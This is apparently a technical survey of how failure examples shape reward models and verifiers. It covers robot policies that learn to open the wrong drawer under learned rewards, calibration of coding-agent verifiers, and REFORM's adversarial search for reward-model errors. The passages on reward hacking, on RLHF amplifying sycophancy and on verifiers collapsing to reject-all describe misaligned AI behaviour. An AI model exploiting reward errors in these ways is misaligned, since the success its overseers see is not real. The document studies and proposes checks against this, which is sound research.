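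The failure labels were useful even without a reward model. Zhao and colleagues used them to find the kinds of action that the policy most often got wrong, then trained the policy to imitate matching segments from successful demonstrations. Average success on the same five tasks rose from 38.0% to 46.2%, compared with 39.6% when the segments were chosen at random. The 8.2-point gain is about two thirds of the gain from the structured reward, and this method has no reward model for the policy to exploit.

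## Failures that look like success: the wrong-drawer experiments

Reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward, is usually easy to notice because the reward rises while the policy gets no better at its task. In a typical case from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model rewarded a policy for assembling a nut before the nut was in place. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is harder to notice, in which a robot got better at its task but also became more likely to perform the correct action on the wrong object.

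The reward models in their experiments had already trained on many negatives. Robometer had learned from failed attempts, reversed videos and videos of robots doing a different task, and RoboReward from successful videos paired with instructions they did not fulfil. Even so, Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave its top score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. Training a real robot with RoboReward's scores raised its success rate from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% when they used Robometer's. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot was supposed to put an onion in a pot but moved an egg instead. The correct score was 1 out of 5, but the two versions of RoboReward gave 4 and 5. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer makes the same kind of error.

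### Training a robot to open a drawer

In the main experiment, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. Most of the remaining failures make little progress.

The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% and failed in some other way in 68.7%. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 attempts per run. At the end of each attempt, the policy received Robometer's estimated probability of success as its reward. In the control runs, it received the true reward, the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage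 points.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, using its developers' recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Both figures rose in every Robometer run. The 1.6-point increase under the true reward is within the margin of error (±3.6). After three more runs with each reward, policies trained on Robometer's reward had 8.3 points (±3.3) more wrong-drawer failures than those trained on the true reward.

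The developers' recipe in the last row penalizes the policy for each step, rewards predicted progress, and ends the attempt once Robometer's probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the probability reached that threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second initial policy, which had already had some training with both reward models. They compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after five Robometer runs. Of the attempts that had first failed in some way other than opening the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. Training seems to have taught the robot to open drawers without teaching it which one to open.

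The researchers also ran the policies from the main experiment on a real arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. Each row below covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on the true reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

The gap in wrong-drawer failures between the last two rows is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The three policies trained on Robometer each opened the wrong drawer 9 to 11 times in 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 times for those trained on the true reward. All training was in simulation, so the trials show that the behavior carries over to a real robot, but not that training on a real robot would produce it. Robometer's scores for videos of the real trials suggest that it would, since wrong-drawer failures averaged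 0.59 before reinforcement learning and successes only 0.34.

### How a good AUC hides the problem

On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUC for successes against all failures is 0.850, which looks respectable. Against wrong-drawer failures alone it is 0.539, barely better than chance. The two figures are compatible because AUC is an average over pairs of one success and one failure, and most of the failures are of the other kind:

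$$\text{AUC}_{\text{all}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{other}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{wrong}}$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ are the numbers of wrong-drawer and other failures. The weight $\lambda$ is 14.1/(14.1 + 68.7), or 0.17. The AUC against other failures must therefore be (0.850 − 0.17 × 0.539)/0.83, or about 0.91, which matches the 0.914 that Luo and colleagues measured.

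Wrong-drawer failures have so little weight in the overall AUC that it barely reflects how well Robometer detects them. The overall AUC would rise only to 0.93 if Robometer separated them perfectly from successes, and would still be 0.76 if it always ranked them above successes. Across 20,992 attempts by the second initial policy and others trained from it, Robometer ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes more often than not (AUC 0.372), but its overall AUC was 0.813. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-drawer failures.

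In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) also found that AUC was a poor predictor of training results. They trained a real robot with several versions of Robometer, which gave 15 combinations of reward model and task. The correlation between AUC and the robot's success after training was 0.24, too weak to distinguish from zero with only 15 data points. *RoboReward* found a much stronger link between accuracy and performance in simulation.

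Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer's scores depend on which drawer the instruction names by changing the instruction and scoring the same videos again. With "open the top drawer", the average score for attempts that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75, when it should have fallen. The average for attempts that had opened the top drawer went from 0.62 to 0.60. With "pick up the cup", both averages fell below 0.02. Robometer can evidently tell opening a drawer from lifting a cup, but not one drawer from another. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake when the instruction named the top drawer, giving an average of 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that had opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that had opened the top one.

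Robometer's training negatives may have been too easy to teach this distinction. Liang and colleagues drew the videos of different tasks from anywhere in their collection of about a million. A video of a robot folding a towel obviously doesn't fulfil "open the middle drawer", so a model can reject it without learning to tell drawers apart. They chose one dataset partly because its scenes contain similar objects, such as a lighter and a darker tray, but it supplied only 2,254 of the recordings. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing the mix of training videos.

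### Which outcomes grow during training

A wrong-drawer failure doesn't need to score higher than a success to become more common. Luo and colleagues show this with the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which the policy $\pi$ earns rewards but pays a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, here distributions over attempts. A large $\beta$ means a heavy penalty and therefore weak optimization. The same objective can be written as

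$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta), \qquad \pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all attempts $\tau$ add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi_\beta$. This policy multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with its reward.

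Now group the attempts by outcome. Let $p_0(c)$ be the initial share of outcome $c$, $\bar r_c$ its mean reward and $\bar r$ the mean reward of all attempts. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the share after training is

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]} \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

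Under weak optimization, then, an outcome becomes more common when its mean reward is above the overall mean. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for chat models that agree with a user's false belief. It also shows that the change is small when the initial model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because there is little to amplify.

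On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. With $\beta = 2$, for example, the formula raises the share of successes from 17.2% to 20.0%, but it also raises the share of wrong-drawer failures from 14.1% to 16.1%. The share of other failures falls from 68.7% to 63.9% because they score much lower.

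Training a reward model on additional ordinary failures could therefore make this problem worse. Suppose extra examples of missed grasps lowered the average score of other failures from 0.18 to 0.05 and did not change the other scores. The overall mean would fall to 0.23, so wrong-drawer failures would be 0.38 above it instead of 0.29. With the same $\beta$, both wrong-drawer failures and successes would grow faster. The overall AUC would probably improve too, which would make the reward model look safer.

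Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In a smaller set of experiments, Luo and colleagues let the policy choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each producing different movements. In the two GRPO runs, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. A developer would notice this familiar kind of reward hacking from the success rate.

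### Checking a reward model before training

The rule depends only on the initial policy's attempts, so developers can apply it before they train anything. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

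The last step requires knowing which attempts would replace each other. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the overall mean. In the researchers' second task, a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, not its colour. If training strengthened its preference for the decoy's position, wrong stacks would replace correct ones, so the comparison is between wrong and correct stacks.

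Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from the second of the two positions. When a near-red decoy was in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the check flagged that layout. The researchers set their predictions for all three layouts before training.

| Layout | Predicted effect on wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|
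| Red cube first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, red cube second | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Red cube first, near-red or blue decoy second | No increase | 18% → 0% |

Training on the true reward removed wrong stacks from the first layout too, so the increase there came from Robometer. The third layout is the most demanding test. When the decoy was blue, Robometer scored the red cube clearly higher than the decoy. The policy favored the same position with both decoys, so the researchers expected the blue cases to outweigh the near-red ones, and they did. Applied to the near-red cases alone, the formula would have predicted a growing share of wrong stacks. Using the check therefore requires understanding how the policy chooses.

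The check was right in all nine of their studies, including seven in which they made the prediction before training. It needs labels for only 120 to 512 attempts. But the nine studies cover just two tasks, and somebody has to think of the wrong-object failure before anyone can label it. The check also can't detect behaviour that first appears during training.

### Three repairs

Luo and colleagues tried three ways of changing the reward. The table gives the results on the drawer task for each of the two initial policies.

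| Initial policy and reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| **First policy, before training** | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | 31.3% | 16.0% |
| Robometer, but zero if another object moves | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| **Second policy, before training** | 23.0% | 16.6% |
| Robometer | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| Verifier trained on outcome labels | 38.8% | 15.4% |
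| Robometer multiplied by the verifier | 38.5% | 16.0% |

The verifier is a simple classifier that predicts success from the policy's camera features. The researchers fitted it to 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, including 91 successes. Three quarters of the attempts came from policies in earlier training runs, some of which had trained against a learned reward. The verifier gave the second policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall mean of 0.12, and training on its score did not make those failures more frequent. Multiplying its score by Robometer's gave no further benefit, so the benefit came entirely from the labels.

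The stacking task had two versions of a verifier, one using 456 labels and the other 2,536. With a blue decoy and the 2,536-label version, four runs of the restricted experiment ended with 50 to 63 correct stacks out of 64. Four runs trained on LIV, a model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction, ended with 2 to 6 correct stacks.

Re-rendering requires no labels. After each attempt, the researchers return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position in the simulator, re-render the frames and score them with Robometer. A robot that opened only the upper drawer now appears to have opened nothing. Wrong-drawer failures then average 0.19, below the overall mean of 0.27, while successes keep nearly all their score. On the stacking layout that the check had flagged, three runs ended with no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real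 robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training, and succeeded about as often. Re-rendering the frames without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

The method depends on a simulator and on knowing which objects the instruction names. It also hides side effects. If a robot toppled a bowl while completing its task, re-rendering would put the bowl upright again, and the new images would give the reward model no basis for lowering the score.

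The third repair looks like a simpler version of the second. It keeps Robometer's score only if no unnamed object has moved more than 1 mm, and otherwise gives zero. But opening one drawer tends to nudge the others, so the rule turned 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes (97%) into false negatives. In the one run that used it, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. Wrong-drawer failures also fell, from 72 to 29, so the reward would look like an improvement if judged only by its false positives. But they fell mainly because the robot now failed in other ways, and those other failures rose from 352 to 458.

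### Would wrong-object negatives help?

Luo and colleagues recommend that reward-model training sets include hard negatives in which the robot performs the same action on a different object in the scene. They did not retrain Robometer or RoboReward on such examples.

The verifier result partly supports this. It shows that camera images contain enough information to tell the two drawers apart, and that a few hundred labelled attempts can produce a reward that doesn't encourage the mistake. But the verifier learned what success looks like for one task and receives no instruction, whereas a general reward model has to work out from an instruction which object matters, in scenes it has never seen. The researchers also didn't train a version without the wrong-drawer failures, so it's unclear how much those examples contributed.

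Thiruvenkadam and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on new failures, using five or ten attempts per task in the versions they tested on a robot. The attempts came from a person guiding the arm, a robot policy, videos of human hands or a simulator. The researchers used each version to train a real robot on three tasks. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73% with the fine-tuned versions. The original's largest problem was in stacking cups. It gave a score of about 0.5 before any cup had moved, and training with it lowered success from 45% to 5%.

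These gains are encouraging, but the researchers didn't compare them with fine-tuning on successes alone, and the robot's reward also included a person's judgement of whether it had succeeded. More data did not always help. After fine-tuning on twenty attempts per task from the robot policy, Robometer ranked test attempts worse than it had before, although the training had also lasted longer. The results also don't isolate the effect of wrong-object failures. In the simulated failures, for instance, the robot handled the right object but made mistakes such as missing its grip, letting go too early or putting the object in the wrong place.

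## How many failures to include: a reward model for coding agents

In several of the robot experiments, adding failures also enlarged the training set, so part of the gain may have come from the extra data. Shum and colleagues isolated the effect of failures for coding agents by keeping the number of training examples fixed and changing only the share that were failures.

### Scores and labels

The verifier, SWE-RM, receives the final code change and the record of an agent's attempt to fix a software issue, which may include up to 100 rounds of opening files, editing code and running commands. It answers YES or NO. Its score $r$ is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75.

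The labels come from tests that fail on the broken code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Shum and colleagues collected over 400,000 attempts by three models and kept about 100,000. Some tests are so strict that they reject good fixes, so the researchers dropped every issue that no attempt had solved. This removes some false negatives from the labels, but it also discards genuine failures on the hardest issues. It doesn't remove bad fixes that lenient tests accept.

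### Varying the ratio

The researchers tested each verifier on two agents' attempts at 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark checked by people. Each agent made 32 attempts at each issue. The smaller agent, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, solves 51.6% of the issues on a single try, and the larger one, Qwen3-Coder-Max, solves 67.0%. "Best of 32" is the share of issues solved when the verifier picks one of the 32 attempts.

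| Successes : failures in training | AUC, smaller agent | AUC, larger agent | ECE, smaller agent | ECE, larger agent | Best of 32, smaller agent | Best of 32, larger agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
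| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

Between the first row and the last, AUC fell by only 0.027 for the smaller agent and 0.017 for the larger, while ECE more than quadrupled for both. The ratio hardly affected the choice of the best attempt. The larger agent's results span 2.4 points, or 12 issues out of 500, and the 1:4 verifier had the highest result.

With the total fixed, more failures also means fewer successes. Out of every 9,000 examples, 6,000 are successes at 2:1 but only 1,000 at 1:8. The small loss of AUC could therefore come from having too few successes rather than too many failures. Shum and colleagues adopted 2:1, but they had too few successes to test a higher ratio, so the best ratio may be higher. They also didn't train a verifier on successes alone, so the experiment shows how the mix matters once a third or more of the data are failures, but not whether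 to include failures.

### Why extra failures lower the scores

Shum and colleagues don't explain why calibration suffered so much more than ranking. A likely explanation, which they did not test, follows from Bayes' rule. A classifier that fits its training data well learns these odds of success for a trajectory $\tau$:

$$\frac{P(s=1 \mid \tau)}{P(s=0 \mid \tau)} = \frac{p(\tau \mid s=1)}{p(\tau \mid s=0)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}$$

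The first factor is the evidence in the trajectory, meaning how much more often successes look like it than failures do. The second is the ratio of successes to failures in the training data. Changing that ratio multiplies the odds for every trajectory by the same number. This changes the scores but not their order, so the AUC stays the same.

When successes and failures are equally likely to produce a trajectory, the evidence factor is 1, so the verifier's score is the share of successes in its training data. If the agent succeeds 67% of the time, the correct score is 0.67. Training with a 2:1 ratio of successes to failures gives that score, but training at 1:8 gives 0.11. Stronger evidence doesn't remove the error. For a trajectory ten times as common among successes as among failures, the correct score is 0.95. The 2:1 verifier gives 0.95, but the 1:8 verifier gives only 0.56.

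The next table compares the error this account predicts with the measured ECE. The predicted error is the gap between the agent's success rate and the score for an uninformative trajectory. It is an upper limit, because the ratio alone would cause a smaller error in a verifier that had some real evidence.

| Ratio | Score for an uninformative trajectory | Smaller agent: most the ratio can explain | Measured ECE | Larger agent: most the ratio can explain | Measured ECE |
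|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.080 | 0.00 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.132 | 0.17 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.235 | 0.34 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.185 | 0.47 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.349 | 0.56 | 0.541 |

The account fits the 1:8 row well. It also explains why, from the 1:1 row down, ECE is higher for the larger agent's attempts. A pessimistic verifier is further from the truth for an agent that succeeds more often. But three other results don't fit. At 2:1, ECE should be lower for the larger agent's attempts, but it is higher. ECE should be higher at 1:4 than at 1:2, but it is lower for both agents. For the smaller agent, the 1:1 verifier should be almost perfectly calibrated, but it is worse calibrated than the 2:1 verifier.

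Something besides the ratio must be affecting ECE, possibly the source of the attempts. In a separate comparison at 2:1, the ECE for the smaller agent was 0.033 when the training attempts came from several models and 0.148 when they came only from the agent itself. The amount of data matters too, since a verifier trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. Shum and colleagues report one verifier per ratio, so differences of about 0.1 between neighbouring rows could also be due to chance.

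A study in medical statistics tests the same mechanism more cleanly. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) predicted ovarian cancer from patient data in which 19% of the training cases were malignant. They then used three methods to rebalance the training data to equal numbers of malignant and benign cases. AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but the models overestimated the risk of cancer. Their predicted log-odds were too high by 1.32 to 1.50, close to the 1.44 expected from the change in ratio alone. These were logistic regressions with three inputs, so a large language model may follow the rule less closely.

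### Correcting the shift

A developer who knows the ratio can undo its effect without retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a formula which for two classes amounts to

$$\text{corrected odds} = \text{odds from the verifier} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's real success rate. For the 1:8 verifier and the larger agent, the multiplier is about 16. It turns a score of 0.11 into 0.67 and a score of 0.5 into 0.94.

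Re-weighting makes the same correction during training. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that a classifier's probabilities reflect the class ratio of its training data unless the loss weights the classes, in which case they reflect the weights. With one success for every eight failures, the developer could keep all the failures and count each success about 16 times as much as each failure, which would give scores suited to an agent that succeeds 67% of the time.

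Both methods need the success rate, which changes as the agent learns. Saerens and colleagues also describe a way to estimate it from unlabelled attempts: correct the scores using the current estimate, take their average as the new estimate, and repeat until it stops changing. In one test, they trained a neural network on two equally common classes and applied it to data in which one class made up 10%. The method estimated that share at 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share.

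The formula also assumes that successes and failures each look the same in training as they do in use, which is doubtful for synthetic negatives. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) found that the formula corrected classifiers trained after randomly removing examples of the larger class, but not those trained after adding artificial examples of the smaller class. Artificial examples change what the class looks like as well as its size. Fitting a correction curve to held-out labelled data did work, cutting the ECE from 0.061 to 0.021. Liu's models were tree ensembles on tabular data, but the same reasoning applies to a verifier trained on reversed videos or relabelled instructions.

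Keeping every attempt doesn't avoid the problem, because the training data then have the same failure rate as the policy that produced them, such as the roughly 70% in RoboFailAtlas. That rate suits the same policy at the same stage, but it becomes too high as the policy improves.

### What miscalibration does in reinforcement learning

Including more failures in training lowers the reward model's scores. If the pass mark stays fixed, this reduces false positives and increases false negatives, just as raising the pass mark would.

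In reinforcement learning the effect is less obvious. Shum and colleagues argue that miscalibration biases training, but their derivation uses the raw score as the reward. They trained with GSPO, which, like GRPO, calculates advantages by comparing attempts at the same issue, so an error that lowered every score by the same amount would cancel out. The effect of changing the class ratio doesn't cancel out in this way because it compresses some parts of the scale more than others.

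Suppose a well-calibrated verifier trained on two successful attempts for every failed one scores four attempts at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Given the same evidence, a well-calibrated verifier trained on one successful attempt for every eight failed ones would score them at 0.36, 0.13, 0.06 and 0.03.

| Score at 2:1 | Advantage | Score at 1:8 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.3 | 0.36 | 1.7 |
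| 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.13 | −0.1 |
| 0.50 | −0.4 | 0.06 | −0.6 |
| 0.30 | −1.3 | 0.03 | −0.9 |

The second attempt has a 70% chance of being correct, but training with the 1:8 verifier slightly discourages it and favours only the clearest success. The verifier still ranks the attempts in the same order, though, so the damage may be modest, as it was with the stale verifier of Arunkumar and colleagues.

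Shum and colleagues report much larger damage in their training runs. They trained agents with the two verifiers mentioned earlier, which were almost equally good at picking the best attempt but differed in AUC. Training progressed smoothly with verifier A, which had the higher AUC, but became unstable and collapsed with verifier B. A's calibration was also three times better.

In a second comparison, they trained a coding agent with four different rewards. The best one combined SWE-RM with the tests:

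$$\text{reward} = r + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the tests pass} \\ -0.5 & \text{if the agent doesn't finish} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Because $r$ lies between 0 and 1, an attempt that passes the tests never receives a lower reward than one that fails them. The verifier only distinguishes between attempts with the same test result. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved after training.

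| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM and tests | 22.4 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the poorly calibrated verifier and SWE-RM alone, since neither used the tests. The gap on SWE-bench Live is still 8.4 points, even though the poorly calibrated verifier was about as good as SWE-RM at picking the best attempt. A developer who checked only that ability would have missed the problem.

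Neither comparison isolates the effect of calibration, let alone that of the share of failures. Verifier A was trained at a ratio of 2:1 on attempts from several models and collections of issues, while B was trained at 1:4 on attempts from one outside model and one collection. The poorly calibrated verifier had a ratio of 1:2 and the same narrow sources as B, but only 5,000 examples, and its AUC was lower than SWE-RM's. A direct test of calibration would be to train two agents with the same verifier, one on its raw scores and the other on its corrected scores.

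### Verifiers that learn to reject everything

Too many failures can do more harm than shifting the scores if the verifier is trained by reinforcement learning, because it can then earn a high reward by giving the same answer every time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a judge for competitive programming on 20,000 programs, of which 85% were wrong. In a trial run that rewarded only the right verdict, the judge almost stopped testing the programs, going from 4.9 tool calls per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, saw a mathematics verifier drift towards calling every solution false, and trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to prevent this.

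Deng and colleagues kept their ratio and changed the reward. A correct rejection alone now earned only 0.05, and to earn most of the rest, the verifier had to supply an input that made the program fail. Accuracy rose from 71.4% before training to 87.4% after, on a benchmark with one correct program for every two wrong ones. So a verifier can still improve when a large majority of its training examples are failures, if it has to supply evidence for each rejection.

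They also tested an extra penalty for accepting a wrong program. On the 630 harder programs in the benchmark, their precision and recall figures imply that false positives fell from 46 to 31 while false negatives rose from 49 to 78. They left the penalty out of the final version.

Models without such training can have the opposite bias. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) asked an off-the-shelf language model to judge coding attempts, and it caught only 51 of 14,704 failures (0.3%). After training on equal numbers of successes and failures, it caught 64% of the failures and still passed 85% of the successes. Hu and Chong have not yet compared other ratios.

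### Failures in a policy's own training

The right share of failures may differ for a policy, which has to learn what to do as well as how to judge. *Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained a phone-operating agent called VeriGUI to check whether its last action had worked before choosing the next one. The paper created synthetic failures by showing the agent the previous screen again, with a history in which it had just taken a wrong action. The correct response was to report that nothing had changed and try a better action.

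They varied the share of these failures in the first stage of training, when the agent imitates worked examples. "Recovery" in the table is the percentage of staged failures after which the agent chose the right action.

| Successes : failures | Correct steps | Tasks completed | Recovery | Repeats the failed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:0 | 42.6% | 10.0% | 29.7% | 30.4% |
| 90:10 | 42.1% | 10.0% | 30.3% | 29.6% |
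| 70:30 | 41.7% | 13.3% | 45.5% | 26.5% |
| 50:50 | 39.2% | 12.4% | 45.4% | 27.1% |

Making failures 10% of the training data had almost no effect. Making them 30% greatly improved recovery but lowered performance on ordinary steps by about one point. At 50%, performance on ordinary steps fell by another 2.5 points and recovery did not improve further. A plausible reason for the drop is that an agent that spends half its training on recovering from errors gets less practice at normal operation.

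The benefit may be narrower than the recovery figures suggest, because the staged failures in the test also left the screen unchanged. An agent can learn to recognise a repeated screen without learning to notice that it has opened the wrong page. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the agent gained 1 point for a correct report, lost 0.5 for reporting that a successful action had failed, and lost 2 for claiming success after a failure. Adding this reward to one for correct actions raised recovery from 44.9% to 48.1% and correct steps from 42.9% to 44.2%, so the heavier penalty for false positives did not make ordinary operation worse here.

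## Retraining a reward model on its own mistakes: REFORM and OS-Shepherd

Once a reward model recognises most failures, training it on more failures of the same kind helps little. A developer can instead find and train on the attempts that the current model misjudges. Li did this on a small scale with the strings that fooled a language-model judge. Two larger projects have since tried it, one with chat models and one with agents that operate computers.

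### Searching for answers that a reward model misjudges

A reward model may score every answer in its training data correctly and still misjudge a slightly different one. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's own scores to find such answers. Given a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, REFORM looks for a good answer that scores below $y_r$ (a false negative) and a bad answer that scores above $y_c$ (a false positive).

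To find a false negative, they use a language model trained on the dataset's preferences, which should write good answers. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it proposes its five likeliest next tokens, and the reward model scores the answer so far with each of them added. The search then picks the token $v$ that gives

$$\min_{v \,\in\, \text{top } 5}\ \Big[\, r_\theta(x, y_{<i}, v) - \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \Big]$$

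Here $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far and $\pi$ is the language model. The first term pushes the reward down and the second keeps the text fluent, which should produce a good answer that the reward model scores low. The published formula has a plus sign before $\alpha$, which would favour unlikely tokens if $\alpha$ is positive, so the intended sign is presumably minus.

The search for false positives instead uses a second language model, trained on the same data with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. This model proposes tokens, and the search picks those that raise the reward.

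In one example, a user asks for help with a financial crime. Both answers in the dataset provide that help, and the reward model scored them 3.3 and 2.1. The search produced a refusal full of stray capitals and misspellings, which scored −1.2. The low score may reflect the spelling, the refusal or both.

Simpler searches, such as random edits, also found false positives but mostly failed to find false negatives. REFORM found both, though it missed some false positives. It found more false positives when it could choose from ten or more tokens instead of five, but the text was less readable.

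### What retraining changed

Pathmanathan and Huang searched only around the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, where the reward model most clearly preferred the chosen answer. They cite earlier evidence that such pairs have the most influence on training. They then put each misjudged answer into a new pair. A false negative became the chosen answer, paired with the original rejected one, and a false positive became the rejected answer, paired with the original chosen one. Finally, they trained a new reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs.

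They did this for two datasets of helpful and harmful chat answers. Accuracy in the table is the share of ordinary test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

| Dataset | Pairs before | Pairs after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful–Harmless | 42,537 | 46,790 | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 68.75% | 67.01% |

With 512 test pairs per dataset, the losses are about three and nine pairs, which could easily be chance. Both datasets grew by 10%, or two new pairs for every pair selected. The search would have had to succeed every time to find that many mistakes, and it did not, so some of the new pairs may not have been mistakes.

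To test robustness, the researchers altered the chosen answers in the test set by padding them, or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, the retrained model's accuracy fell less than the original's, although it did slightly worse with capitals. It was also more robust than a model trained with RRM, a method that makes the dataset eight times larger by reusing its answers. But these changes test for false negatives, where the model ranks a good answer below a bad one because of, for example, odd spelling. The researchers didn't alter the rejected answers in the same way, so the test doesn't show whether retraining reduced false positives.

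They then used the reward model in three ways: to pick the best of 16 answers, to train a policy by reinforcement learning, and to label pairs for DPO. In each case, a Gemini model rated the resulting answers about as harmful as before or slightly less so. Fluency hardly changed, and the variety of answers fell slightly on some measures. A complete refusal gets the best mark on the harmfulness scale, so these ratings could not reveal over-refusal.

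Retraining on the mistakes alone made the reward model much less accurate. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on only the new pairs, its ordinary accuracy fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, close to chance. Adding a penalty for changes to the model's internal representations raised this only to 52.32%. A likely reason is that the search selects pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round, so without the original pairs, the model can fit the new ones by reversing what it has learned.

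### Collecting failures for a judge of computer use

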